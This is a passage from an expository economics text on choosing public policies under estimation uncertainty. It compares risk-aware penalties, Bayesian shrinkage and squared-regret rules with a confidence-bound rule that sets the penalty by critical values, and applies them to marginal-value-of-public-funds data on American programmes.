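| 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.96 | 1.92 | 30% |

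The same person uses a different k on a different menu, or on the same menu with better data. With λ at 1, the implied k falls from 1.00 to 0.79 when the studies are four times as large. Risk aversion therefore justifies some penalty in each decision, but not the same k in all of them.

The proof needs convexity because it moves the budget by a small step, which may be impossible with a finite list. In the three-policy example with a dent in its frontier, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2.5, 3), Chernozhukov and colleagues take λ = 5/8. The middle policy then scores 1 − (5/16) × 4 = −0.25, and the other two score about −0.31. So a risk-averse person picks the middle policy, which no k selects. The choice is still efficient, as it always is for a risk-averse person with these beliefs.

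A large λ is harder to justify. On the original list of separate policies, exponential utility selects A until λ exceeds 0.25, and a person with that λ would give up 1.1 units of welfare to remove A's uncertainty. By contrast, a government whose utility is the logarithm of total welfare, and whose total is already 1,000 units, has a λ of about 1/1,000 for small changes. The deduction for A is then 0.0045 units, the implied k is 0.003, and A ranks first by a wide margin. Risk aversion supports a k near 1 only if the decision affects a large part of what the decision maker cares about. That may be true of a small charity with one programme, or a minister whose career depends on one reform, but it is rarely true of a national budget.

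### Disliking a wrong forecast

A second derivation leaves utility linear and changes the loss. Chernozhukov and colleagues take up a suggestion by Liese and Miescke (2008) to combine the problem of selecting an option with the problem of estimating its value. The decision maker minimises the expected value of

regret + k × 1.2533 × |V̂(π) − V(π)|

A normal error with standard deviation s has an average size of about 0.798 × s, and 1.2533 is the inverse of 0.798, so the second term averages k × s(π). Expected regret is a constant minus V̂(π), so minimising the total means maximising V̂(π) − k × s(π). This is exactly the risk-aware rule with a constant k, and it works on both finite and convex menus.

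The weakness is that the loss counts a policy that turns out 3 better than its estimate as just as bad an error as one that turns out 3 worse. A loss that counts only shortfalls fixes this and also leads to a penalty. If the loss is m for each unit by which welfare falls short of the estimate, the expected loss is about 0.4 × m × s(π), so k is 0.4m. On the example menu, the manager who has promised the board the estimated return should choose A if m is 1, and B if m is 2.

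But such a manager could still choose A and promise less. If the cost arises because someone hired staff or built clinics based on the estimate, announcing 8 for A instead of 10 may avoid much of it. The penalty makes most sense when plans have to follow the estimate and large errors disrupt them. Otherwise, it lets the quality of the forecast determine which policy people get.

None of this gives a value for k. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that analysts could offer decision makers hypothetical or real lotteries, or show them a range of allocations from the frontier, and infer k from the choices. They add that there is no universal way to find the right value.

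### Having no single prior

The argument for k = 0 assumed that the decision maker's beliefs follow a normal distribution centred on the estimate. Data alone can't turn a standard error into probabilities for the true value. The decision maker also needs a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and may reasonably doubt that any one prior is right.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms for a decision maker who considers a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the option for which this is highest. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Suppose utility is linear and the set contains every distribution that puts a policy's expected welfare within k standard errors of its estimate. The policy's lowest expected welfare is then V̂(π) − k ×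 s(π), which is again the risk-aware score. The same holds for budget splits if the set of plausible returns is the ellipsoid that robust portfolio methods use.

This derivation does not require concave utility or a convex menu. It also avoids Savage's complaint that under maximin the choice might stay the same however much evidence there is, because the set shrinks as the standard errors fall.

But the rule treats likely and unlikely values inside the set alike. With k = 1.645, the decision maker compares a welfare of 5.1 for A with 7.4 for B, and ignores that A's welfare could as easily be 14.9. The rule also favours the status quo, because a policy whose welfare is known perfectly receives no penalty. The axioms let the decision maker choose the size of the set, so k is again a matter of taste. Using a confidence level sets k by convention, though Andrews and Chen, whom Chernozhukov and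 colleagues cite, argue that the resulting certificate is useful to ambiguity-averse people.

### Squaring the regret

Opocher calls expected regret the mainstream loss in policy choice. It treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 the same as a certain loss of 1. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) propose averaging squared regret instead. The mean of squared regret equals the square of mean regret plus the variance of regret, so this criterion also penalises variation in regret from sample to sample.

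Their opening example is a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success is worth +1, a failure −1 and no treatment 0. EWM treats everyone, but it would treat no one if one success had been a failure. Their large-sample minimax rule for squared regret treats 54 per cent of the population in the first case and 46 per cent in the second.

To see why squaring leads to fractions, suppose the treatment's effect is either +a or −a, and the probability of +a given the data is p. A planner who treats a share δ of the population has a regret of a(1 − δ) if the effect is positive and aδ if it is negative. Expected regret is

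a × [p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ]

which is a straight line in δ, so the best choice is to treat everyone or no one. Expected squared regret is

a² × [p(1 − δ)² + (1 − p)δ²]

which is lowest when δ = p. The share treated equals the probability that the treatment works. Kitagawa and colleagues show that the minimax rule with normal data has exactly this form. If t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a is now also in units of standard errors, then

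δ = 1 / (1 + exp(−2at))

with a set at the value that is hardest for the decision maker. The same probability matching is familiar from Thompson sampling, a method for experiments that continue while people receive treatment. There it has the advantage of producing more information, but in this problem there is nothing further to learn.

The two rules differ most when the data are weak. Kitagawa and colleagues simulate a planner who sees one observation from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The right decision in this case is to treat everyone.

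| | EWM | Minimax rule for squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.365 | 0.270 |
| Average squared regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Probability of regret above 0.95 | about 16% | 1.4% |

The fractional rule avoids most of the very bad outcomes but lowers average welfare by 0.05 units. A planner who cares only about average welfare has no reason to prefer it.

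Squared regret also gives no reason to prefer the more precise of two policies. It leads the planner to hedge when the comparison is uncertain, by splitting the population between the policies. The split depends only on the estimated difference between them and the standard error of that difference, which are 1 and 3.16 for A and B. If the two policies exchanged standard errors, so that A became 10.0 (1.0) and B became 9.0 (3.0), both figures and the split would stay the same. A risk-aware rule with k = 1 would switch from B to A, because it penalizes each policy for its own standard error. Hedging also requires giving a policy to only part of the population, which may be impossible for a law or unacceptable where people expect equal treatment.

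### Bayesian shrinkage

A risk-neutral decision maker can have a good reason to choose B over A without any penalty, if the estimate of 10.0 for A is not the best guess of A's welfare. Policies like these may usually be worth about 7, and values above 11 may be rare. A decision maker with a normal prior that has mean m and standard deviation t should then move each estimate towards m:

posterior mean = m + w × (V̂(π) − m), where w = t² / (t² + s(π)²)

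The weight w on the estimate is near 1 for a precise study and near 0 for a very imprecise one. The table uses a prior with mean 7 and standard deviation 2, and adds a fifth policy, E.

| Policy | Estimate (standard error) | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean | Risk-aware score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 (3.0) | 0.31 | 7.92 | 7.0 |
| B | 9.0 (1.0) | 0.80 | 8.60 | 8.0 |
| C | 7.5 (0.4) | 0.96 | 7.48 | 7.1 |
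| D | 6.0 (0.5) | 0.94 | 6.06 | 5.5 |
| E | 5.0 (3.0) | 0.31 | 6.38 | 2.0 |

B comes first under both methods, but they differ on policies with estimates below the prior mean. Shrinkage raises E's estimate from 5.0 to 6.38, ahead of D, because a poor result in a very imprecise study is only weak evidence that a policy is bad. The risk-aware rule puts E far behind. D has both a higher estimate and a lower standard error than E, so if they were the only options, D alone would be on the efficient frontier, yet a risk-neutral Bayesian would choose E. Imprecision always counts against a policy under the frontier criterion, whereas a Bayesian counts it in a policy's favor when the estimate is below the prior mean.

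The two methods usually agree when several policies have estimates above the prior mean, since the winner will be one of those policies. They disagree when every estimate is below the prior mean. For example, if a city must close all but one of its programmes and all the estimates are below what such programmes normally achieve, a penalty favours a programme whose mediocre performance is estimated precisely.

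Shrinkage also removes the optimizer's curse, provided the prior is right. Each policy's posterior mean is then its expected true welfare given the data, and choosing the policy with the highest posterior mean doesn't change that. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case to donors in the 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Karnofsky objected to ranking charities by rough estimates of the good each dollar does, and proposed combining each estimate with a prior, so that an enormous but very uncertain estimate would hardly change a donor's mind.

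The result depends on the prior, however. If the prior mean stays at 7, A overtakes B when the prior standard deviation rises from 2 to above 3.87. If the standard deviation stays at 2, A overtakes B when the prior mean rises above about 8.4. People who disagree about what such policies usually achieve can therefore disagree about the choice even if they accept every number in the studies. An official may also find it hard to defend a decision that rests on a personal prior.

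Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the policies on the menu. In the simplest version, the prior mean is the average estimate. The estimates vary partly because the policies differ and partly because of sampling error, so the prior variance is the variance of the estimates minus the average squared standard error. For policies A to D, the average estimate is 8.1, the variance of the estimates is 3.06 and the average squared standard error is 2.60, which gives a prior variance of 0.46. The posterior means are 8.2 for A, 8.4 for B, 7.7 for C and 6.7 for D. B again has the highest posterior mean, but by a smaller margin.

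Four policies are far too few to estimate the prior reliably. Weighting them by precision instead of equally would lower the average from 8.1 to 7.1. The estimate is much more reliable with many comparable policies. The method also assumes that a policy's standard error is unrelated to its true welfare, which fails if, for example, the small studies mostly test new ideas that tend to do poorly. Moon (2025), whom Chernozhukov and colleagues cite as an alternative to their approach, proposes an empirical Bayes method for choosing among policies of uncertain welfare.

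A decision maker can both shrink the estimates and penalize imprecision. The derivation of the penalty from risk aversion works for any normal beliefs, including those that already contain a prior. Shrinkage gives A a posterior mean of 7.92 and B a posterior mean of 8.60, and it lowers the standard deviation of the decision maker's beliefs from 3.0 to 1.66 for A and from 1.0 to 0.89 for B. A risk-averse Bayesian would then subtract a penalty based on these smaller standard deviations. Using a penalty in place of shrinkage confuses the belief that high and imprecise estimates are usually too high with a dislike of uncertainty, which would remain even if they were not.

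### Concern for people who are badly off

A penalty on the standard error does not address concern for the people a policy leaves worst off, though some people want a cautious rule for that reason. If one programme gives half its participants 20 and the other half nothing, and another gives everyone 9, a risk-aware rule with any moderate k would choose the first when both have had large trials.

Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, change the definition of welfare instead. Their measure is the average outcome among the worst-off fraction α of the population:

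W_α(π) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the outcome that a share u of people fall at or below under the policy. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average. As α approaches zero it approaches the outcome of the single worst-off person, which Fan and colleagues connect to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the least advantaged. With α at one half, the programme that helps only half its participants has a welfare of 0, and the one that gives everyone 9 has a welfare of 9.

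The choice of α can matter a lot. Fan and colleagues give the example of a diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority but harms high-risk patients. A rule based on average outcomes might prescribe it to nearly everyone. In data from a large American job-training experiment, they find that policies aimed at the bottom 25 or 30 per cent of outcomes do reasonably well under a range of welfare measures, while policies aimed at the bottom 80 per cent can cause substantial losses for the bottom quarter.

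Their measure concerns true outcomes, so it does not depend on the size of the study. But it still has to be estimated, so a decision maker who adopts it must still decide whether to penalise imprecision. The imprecision may even be greater, because the average for the worst-off quarter depends mainly on the outcomes of a quarter of the sample. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the standard error of that average is about 1.4 times that of the ordinary average from the same trial.

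## Setting the penalty so that a welfare guarantee holds

Risk aversion, dislike of forecast errors and ambiguity aversion can all justify penalising imprecision with a positive k, but its size depends on the official's preferences, and few officials know whether theirs imply 0.8 or 2. Officials can say how confident they want to be in the welfare figure they announce with the policy, so Chernozhukov and colleagues base k on that confidence level instead. Their lower-bound rule, PoLeCe (policy learning with confidence), sets k so that the highest score, V̂(π) − k × s(π), is also a level of welfare that the chosen policy reaches with, for example, 95 per cent confidence.

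### Why the guarantee holds

Since a policy's estimate is V(π) + s(π) × Z(π), its score is

V̂(π) − k × s(π) = V(π) + s(π) × [Z(π) − k]

The score is at or below the true welfare exactly when Z(π) is at most k. The standard error affects how far the score is from the true welfare, but not whether it is above or below it.

So every policy on the menu has a score at or below its true welfare exactly when the largest of the errors Z(π) is at most k. Let the critical value q be the number that this largest error does not exceed in a share 1 − α of samples. If k equals q, the scores are simultaneous lower confidence bounds, which means they all hold together with probability 1 − α.

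The chosen policy is on the menu, so its bound holds whenever all of them do, however the data led to the choice. The lower-bound rule picks the policy with the highest bound and reports that bound, L. With probability at least 1 − α,

welfare of the best policy ≥ welfare of the chosen policy ≥ L

so the reported number is also a lower bound on the best welfare the menu has to offer.

The ordinary multiple of 1.645 is too small for this, as the earlier example with ten equally good policies showed. If the four policies on the example menu were equally good, the reported number would be too high whenever any of their errors exceeded k. With k at 1.645 and independent errors, that happens in 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent, of samples. With k at the critical value, it happens in 5 per cent. No smaller fixed k is enough, because nobody can rule out in advance that the policies are equally good.

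In other states of the world, the bound holds more often than the guarantee requires. For example, if one policy is so much better than the others that the rule always picks it, only the error in that policy's estimate matters, and the bound holds in 98.7 per cent of samples.

The construction is older than its use in policy choice. In *Intersection Bounds*, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) studied quantities that must lie above several limits, each of which has to be estimated. The welfare of the best policy is one such quantity, because it is at least as high as the welfare of every policy on the menu. Taking the highest estimated limit tends to give too high an answer, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. They therefore subtracted a critical value times the standard error from each estimate before taking the highest.

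### The confidence level also changes the choice

A single standard normal error is at most k with probability Φ(k), so the largest of four independent errors is at most k with probability Φ(k)⁴. The critical value therefore solves Φ(k)⁴ = 1 − α. The table gives the resulting bounds for the example menu.

| Confidence | Critical value | A: 10.0 (3.0) | B: 9.0 (1.0) | C: 7.5 (0.4) | D: 6.0 (0.5) |
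|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 7.01 | **8.00** | 7.10 | 5.50 |
| 90% | 1.943 | 4.17 | **7.06** | 6.72 | 5.03 |
| 95% | 2.234 | 3.30 | **6.77** | 6.61 | 4.88 |
| 99% | 2.806 | 1.58 | 6.19 | **6.38** | 4.60 |

At 95 per cent confidence the rule picks B, with a lower confidence bound of 6.77. At 99 per cent it picks C, with a bound of 6.38. It switches at about 97.5 per cent, where the critical value passes 2.5, the penalty at which B and C tie. It picks A only at confidence levels below 23 per cent.

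So α determines both how often the reported number may be too high and how much estimated welfare the decision maker gives up for precision. An official who moves from 95 to 99 per cent to be surer of the number also ends up with a different policy, whose estimate is 1.5 lower. The 95 per cent convention comes from hypothesis testing, and there is no particular reason for it to match anyone's willingness to trade welfare for precision.

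The official can separate choosing a policy from reporting a welfare guarantee, though, because the 95 per cent bounds hold for every policy at once. Someone who prefers C for reasons outside the data can choose it and report a lower bound of 6.61, and someone who follows EWM and chooses A can report 3.30. The lower-bound rule gives the highest guarantee available from this set of bounds.

### Menu size and correlation

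A longer menu gives more chances for a large error, so the critical value rises. With independent estimates and 95 per cent confidence:

| Policies on the menu | Critical value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 |
| 3 | 2.121 |
| 4 | 2.234 |
| 10 | 2.568 |
| 100 | 3.283 |
| 1,000 | 3.884 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.322 |

The increase is slow, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. A cruder method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among the p policies. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) gives its critical value as Φ⁻¹(1 − α/p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. The value is 2.241 for four policies and 3.291 for a hundred, only slightly larger than the exact values when the estimates are independent.

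A critical value calculated for independent estimates is larger than necessary when the estimates are positively correlated, because their errors tend to be large in the same samples. Under perfect correlation, all the policies have the same standardised error, and the critical value is 1.645 however many policies there are. If a trial compares four treatments with one control group, and all five groups have the same size and the same spread of outcomes, the estimated gains have correlations of one half and the critical value is 2.16. For a hundred such treatments it is about 3.05. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2022) warn in *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* that corrections which assume independence become far too cautious when there are many strongly correlated estimates. If an analyst used 3.283, the value for a hundred independent estimates, when the estimates were perfectly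 correlated, the reported lower bound would be too high in 0.05 per cent of samples instead of 5 per cent.

Because the critical value depends on menu size, adding poor policies to the menu can change which of the better ones the rule picks. Suppose we add five policies to the example menu, each with an independent estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.5. The critical value for nine policies is 2.53, and the rule picks C over B whenever the critical value is above 2.5, so it now picks C, although nothing about B or C has changed. Chernoff objected to minimax regret for a similar reason.

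### Finding the critical value by simulation

Few real menus have correlations as simple as these, so analysts usually find the critical value by simulation. For a list of policies, the Gaussian bootstrap works as follows:

1. Estimate the correlations between the policies' errors.
2. Draw one random error for each policy from a normal distribution with those correlations, and record the largest.
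3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the number that 95 per cent of the recorded values fall at or below.

When every estimate comes from the same dataset, the analyst can simulate the estimation errors without computing a correlation matrix. Each person in the data has a score for each policy. The analyst draws one random normal number per person and uses the same numbers for every policy. For each policy, the analyst multiplies each person's deviation from the average score by that person's number, then averages the results over people. Two policies that treat most people alike then get similar simulated errors. *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* calls this the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap.

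Chernozhukov and colleagues need two conditions for the guarantee to hold when the errors are only approximately normal. First, the true standardised errors must jointly behave like correlated normal errors. This approximation only has to be accurate for events of the form "each error lies in its own interval", which include the event that every error is at most k. Second, the simulated errors must match the same normal distribution. If the first discrepancy is at most r, and the second is at most r except with probability at most d, the reported number is valid with probability at least 1 − α − 2r − d.

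These conditions can hold even with far more policies than observations. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) showed this for the largest of many averages, and later papers sharpened the result. It mainly requires that outcomes do not have very heavy tails and that no policy's score has a variance close to zero. The scores can be correlated in any way, which matters because many treatment rules on the same menu differ for only a few people.

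The theorems are less reassuring about any particular sample size. For bounded scores, the error is at most of the order of

(log⁵(pn) / n)^(1/4)

which goes to zero as the number of observations n grows, even if the menu size p grows much faster than n. But with 10,000 observations and 100 policies the expression equals about 2.7, and an error in a probability can never exceed 1. The formula shows that the method works eventually, and simulations have to show whether it works at ordinary sample sizes. Those in *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* are fairly encouraging: the approximation is good in the tails, and in smaller samples it errs somewhat on the cautious side. *High-dimensional bootstrap and asymptotic expansion* (2024) notes that in numerical experiments, bootstrap methods that also match the skewness of the data tend to do better than the normal version.

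Small studies are the obvious danger, because the penalty for a large menu depends on the far tail of the distribution. Suppose each of a hundred policies has a separate trial of ten people, with normal outcomes. Each standard error is then a rough estimate, so the correct penalty is about 4.8 standard errors instead of 3.283.

### Budget splits and other infinite menus

A budget can be split in infinitely many ways, which might seem to require an infinite critical value. It does not, because all the splits share the errors of the same few programmes. With independent estimates there is even a formula. Let Zⱼ be the standardised error of programme j and wⱼ its share of the budget times its standard error. The standardised error of the split is

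Σ wⱼZⱼ / √(Σ wⱼ²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when the weights wⱼ are proportional to the positive errors and zero for the rest. Its maximum is the square root of the sum of the squared positive errors. If the four programmes have errors of 1.2, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the worst split has an error of √(1.44 + 0.81 + 0.09), or 1.53. This is larger than the largest single error, 1.2, because a split can combine several overestimates.

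Each error is positive with probability one half, so the number of positive errors among J programmes behaves like the number of heads in J coin tosses. Given j positive errors, the sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with j degrees of freedom. The critical value q therefore solves

Σⱼ (J choose j) × 2⁻ᴶ × Pr(χ²ⱼ ≤ q²) = 1 − α

where the sum runs from 0 to J, and the term for j = 0 counts as a value of zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that this depends only on the number of programmes and not on their standard errors.

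| Programmes | Critical value, one programme only | Critical value, any split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.955 | 2.057 |
| 4 | 2.234 | 2.549 |
| 8 | 2.490 | 3.186 |

The guarantee can rise even when the critical value is higher. If the decision maker can split a budget among all four programmes on the example menu, the rule gives 6 per cent to A, 37 per cent to B and 57 per cent to C. The estimate is 8.21 and the standard error is 0.47, so the reported bound is 8.21 − 2.549 × 0.47, or 7.01. This is higher than the 6.77 available from a single programme because diversification lowers the standard error enough to more than offset the larger critical value.

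The formula no longer applies if the estimates are correlated or the shares have upper and lower limits. The analyst then has to find the largest standardised error for each simulated draw, which is hard to do directly. Chernozhukov and colleagues instead search for it by testing trial values c. For each c, a standard solver finds the split that maximises the simulated error minus c times the standard error. If that maximum is positive, some split has a standardised error above c, so the analyst raises c. Otherwise, the analyst lowers it.

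Policies that assign treatment according to continuous characteristics, such as income, are harder to handle because no short list of estimation errors determines all the others. The proof replaces the infinite set of policies with a fine grid and shows that policies between the grid points don't behave very differently. The critical value then depends on how much the errors vary across the whole class of policies rather than on how many errors there are. The theory also takes the set of policies as given, so an analyst who uses the data to choose that set should do so with one part of the sample and apply the selection rule to the rest.

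### Screening out clearly inferior policies

A policy with no chance of being chosen raises the critical value as much as a strong candidate does, as the example with five hopeless policies showed. The natural remedy is to correct only for policies that could plausibly be chosen. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) applies this idea to confidence intervals in general. In a clinical trial, it corrects for the reasonably effective treatments, and the clearly ineffective ones barely widen the intervals.

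The difficulty is that the data also determine which policies look hopeless, and that judgement can be wrong. Romano, Shaikh and Wolf dealt with a similar problem in testing many inequalities by reserving part of the permitted error for the first step. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) uses the same device: if the first step may fail with probability τ, the second step runs at level 1 − α + τ instead of 1 − α. Chernozhukov and colleagues adapt it to policy choice. They set aside γ = α/10, so a 5 per cent error budget becomes 0.5 per cent for the screen and 4.5 per cent for the bounds. The procedure has four steps:

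1. Find k₁, the number that the largest error in either direction stays within in 99.5 per cent of samples. The upper limits V̂(π) + k₁ × s(π) and the matching lower limits then all hold together with that probability.
2. Find q̄, the ordinary critical value at 95.5 per cent, and compute a benchmark: the highest score on the menu when the penalty is 2k₁ + q̄.
3. For each policy, compute the shift, which is the amount by which its upper limit falls short of the benchmark, or zero if it does not fall short.
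4. Simulate the largest error again, but first subtract from each policy's error its shift divided by its standard error. The 95.5 per cent point of this maximum is the new penalty.

For example, if three policies have estimates of 1.00, 0.60 and 0.50, all with standard errors of 0.02, then k₁ is 3.143 and q̄ is 2.164. The penalty in step 2 is therefore 8.45, and the benchmark is 1.00 − 8.45 × 0.02, or 0.831. The second policy's upper limit is 0.663, which is 0.168, or 8.4 standard errors, below the benchmark. A normal error is almost never that large, so the policy has almost no effect on the maximum.

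The guarantee still holds because it can fail in only two ways. Either the first-step limits are wrong for some policy, which has a probability of 0.5 per cent, or they are right and the largest shifted error exceeds the new penalty, which has a probability of at most 4.5 per cent. With normal errors and known standard errors, the total probability of failure is at most 5 per cent.

Chernozhukov and colleagues try the screen on four invented menus with independent estimates. The last column gives the share of 10,000 simulated samples in which the chosen policy's welfare was at least the reported number. The simulations treat the listed estimates as the true values.

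| Menu: estimates (standard errors) | Penalty without / with screen | Reported bound without / with | Bound held without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (0.02), 0.60 (0.02), 0.50 (0.02) | 2.121 / 1.695 | 0.958 / 0.966 | 98.2% / 95.5% |
| 1.00 (0.02), 0.90 (0.30), 0.50 (0.02) | 2.121 / 2.000 | 0.958 / 0.960 | 97.4% / 96.5% |
| 1.00 (0.02), 0.50 (0.40), 0.30 (0.40) | 2.121 / 2.164 | 0.958 / 0.957 | 98.4% / 98.2% |
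| 1.00 (0.02), and 99 policies at 0.50 (0.02) | 3.283 / 1.695 | 0.934 / 0.966 | 99.9% / 95.8% |

Screening helps most on the last menu, where it removes all 99 poor policies, lowers the penalty from 3.283 to 1.695, and raises the reported bound by 1.6 standard errors of the leading policy. On the second menu, screening keeps the imprecise rival at 0.90, as it should, because that policy is the most likely to mislead the decision maker.

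On the third menu, the rivals are poor but imprecisely estimated, so their upper limits are high and none drops out. The screen raises the penalty slightly, to 2.164, because the first step uses up part of the error budget for no benefit. The same happens on the original four-policy menu, where the penalty rises from 2.234 to 2.275 and the bound for B falls from 6.77 to 6.72. When the five hopeless policies are added, the screen shifts each of them by about 2 standard errors. This lowers the penalty from 2.53 to 2.28, and the rule goes back to choosing B.

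The screen is hard to trigger. With three policies and equal standard errors, a policy must trail the leader by about 11.6 standard errors before it gets any shift. The benchmark has to be this low because the guarantee applies to the selected policy and the shifts contain sampling error. If the decision maker only wanted a lower bound on the welfare of the best policy, a benchmark with penalty k₁ would be enough, and the required gap would be about 6.3 standard errors. The screen is most promising for large menus of precisely estimated policies, such as treatment rules defined over many groups of people.

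### Deciding before seeing the data

The decision maker must choose α, and decide whether to screen, before looking at the data. If they compute the bound with and without the screen and report the higher one, the reported bound may not have 95 per cent confidence, because each bound can fail in up to 5 per cent of samples and the two can fail in different samples.

Choosing α after seeing the estimates can be much worse. Suppose a ministry approves only policies with a guaranteed welfare of at least 7. On the example menu, B's lower bound is 6.77 at 95 per cent confidence but just reaches 7.0 at 91 per cent, so an official might report "at least 7, with 91 per cent confidence". If the official always adjusts the confidence level until the bound reaches 7, and every policy is really worth 6.9, every report is wrong.

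### What the guarantee means

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, study recommendations that come with a bound on their loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α whatever the true state of the world. They call these P-certified decisions, and the lower-bound rule is one example. They stress that the probability refers to repeated samples and applies before the data arrive. Once the decision maker has computed the lower bound, either the chosen policy's welfare is at least that high or an event with probability at most α has occurred.

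An insurance example illustrates the guarantee. An analyst who trusts it could sell insurance for 5 cents that pays $1 if the bound is wrong. As long as customers must buy before anyone sees the data, the analyst does not lose money on average. The analyst could not safely offer the same price after the data are seen, because some customers would have other information.

The 95 per cent is therefore not the probability that B is worth at least the reported 6.77, which depends on what one believed before seeing the data. For someone with no prior information, that probability is 98.7 per cent. Someone who thought such policies were typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 1, would now hold a belief centred on 7 and put the probability at only about 63 per cent.

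The 95 per cent guarantee applies to the rule as a whole, not separately to each policy it might choose. If all four policies on the example menu were equally good, the rule would pick A in only about 2 per cent of samples, but the reported number would be too high in roughly half of those, because under such a heavy penalty A usually wins only when its estimate is far too high. The overall failure rate is still 5 per cent because the rule nearly always picks another policy.

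Andrews and Chen consider how a decision maker with a safe option of known value can use this kind of guarantee. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1, the safe option gives 0.6, and the decision maker adopts the recommended policy only if its reported bound is at least 0.6. If the bound is valid, an adopted policy gives at least as much welfare as the safe option. The bound is invalid at most 5 per cent of the time, and the loss relative to the safe option is then at most 0.6, so expected welfare is at least 0.57 in every state of the world. This protects someone who cannot check the analysis, but it is weak evidence that the analysis is good, because an analyst who ignored the data and always reported 0 would meet the same standard. The guarantee is useful only if the reported bound is high enough to affect the decision.

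The protection is also limited to sampling error. Suppose people who did badly dropped out of B's trial, so that its estimate is too high by 1 on average. At a penalty of 2.234, B's own bound then exceeds B's true welfare in about 11 per cent of samples, compared with 1.3 per cent for an unbiased trial. A larger trial makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks but the bias does not. With four times as many participants, the standard error falls to 0.5, the bias equals two standard errors, and the bound is too high in about 41 per cent of samples.

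Chernozhukov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their data on American spending programmes. They keep the original studies' modelling choices fixed, although different ways of forecasting lifetime earnings have produced higher returns for preschool programmes. A change of population causes the same problem. If B's trial took place in a prosperous city and the government plans to run B in poor rural districts, 6.77 is a bound only on what B would do for people like those in the city.

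## Results for public spending programmes and randomised trials

Before a government can apply the lower-bound rule to preschool places and health insurance, it needs a measure of welfare that covers both. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated for 133 American policy changes of the past half-century:

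MVPF = benefits to recipients / (initial spending − later savings to the government)

The benefits are what recipients would be willing to pay for the policy, and the net cost includes long-term effects on the government's budget. Suppose a training course costs $1,000 per person and is worth $1,200 to each participant. If it also raises their earnings, so that the government later collects $200 more in tax from each participant, the net cost is $800 per person and the MVPF is 1,200/800, or 1.5.

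*Inference for the Marginal Value of Public Funds* (2024) states that, if a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, moving money from policy B to policy A raises welfare if and only if A has the higher MVPF. For example, moving $1 million of net spending from a policy with an MVPF of 1.2 to one with 1.5 raises benefits by $300,000 at no extra cost to the government. The return on a budget split among several programmes is then the average of their MVPFs, weighted by each programme's share of net spending.

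### Data on fourteen programmes

The Policy Impacts Library, an online collection by Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, holds MVPF estimates for 172 programmes. Chernozhukov and colleagues keep the 14 American programmes that have an estimate from a randomised trial and a finite standard error. They treat the eight programmes for people over 25 and the six for people aged 25 and under as separate menus, since a government may value a dollar for a child differently from a dollar for an adult.

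They infer the standard errors from the library's upper limits, which they take to be the tops of 95 per cent confidence intervals. Such a limit lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, so an estimate of 1.84 with an upper limit of 2.76 has a standard error of 0.92/1.96, or 0.47.

Chernozhukov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because some of the published intervals are asymmetric or include adjustments unrelated to sampling. Asymmetry is natural in a ratio. If the training course's net cost could be anywhere from $400 to $1,200, its MVPF could range from 1 to 3, which is 0.5 below the estimate of 1.5 but 1.5 above it. The lower-bound rule guards against overestimates, so the lower half of the interval is the relevant one. In this example, a standard error inferred from the upper half would be three times as large as one inferred from the lower half, and the rule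 would penalise the programme too heavily.

The analysis also excludes programmes with infinite bounds, which give no usable standard error. An MVPF becomes infinite when later savings cover the whole initial cost, so this may remove some of the best programmes.

Finally, they assume that the 14 estimation errors are independent. This is fairly plausible for sampling error, because the trials enrolled different people. Correlation is a bigger problem within each programme's MVPF, since the benefits and the later savings often come from the same participants. Suppose the standard error is $300 for the training course's benefits and $100 for its later savings. To a first approximation, the standard error of the MVPF is 0.19 if the two errors have a correlation of −1, 0.42 if they are independent and 0.56 if the correlation is 1. *Inference for the Marginal Value of Public Funds* warns that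 confidence intervals based on an assumed correlation may not have their stated coverage. In its own application, the estimates favour moving money from job training to longer unemployment insurance, but they are too uncertain to support that conclusion.

### Computing the best split

With independent errors, the standard error of a split simplifies to √(Σ πⱼ²sⱼ²), where πⱼ is programme j's share and sⱼ its standard error. Let R̂ⱼ be the programme's estimated MVPF. The computation has three steps:

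1. Trace the frontier. For a given k, find the shares that maximise Σ πⱼR̂ⱼ − k × u, where u must be at least as large as the split's standard error. Optimisers call this a second-order cone programme, because the points that satisfy the condition on u form a cone. Standard software solves it quickly, and it cannot get stuck at an inferior split because the objective is concave. Repeating the step for many values of k gives the frontier.
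2. Find the critical value. The government may choose any split and the errors are independent, so the exact formula for budget splits applies. It gives 3.19 for the eight adult programmes and 2.90 for the six youth programmes.
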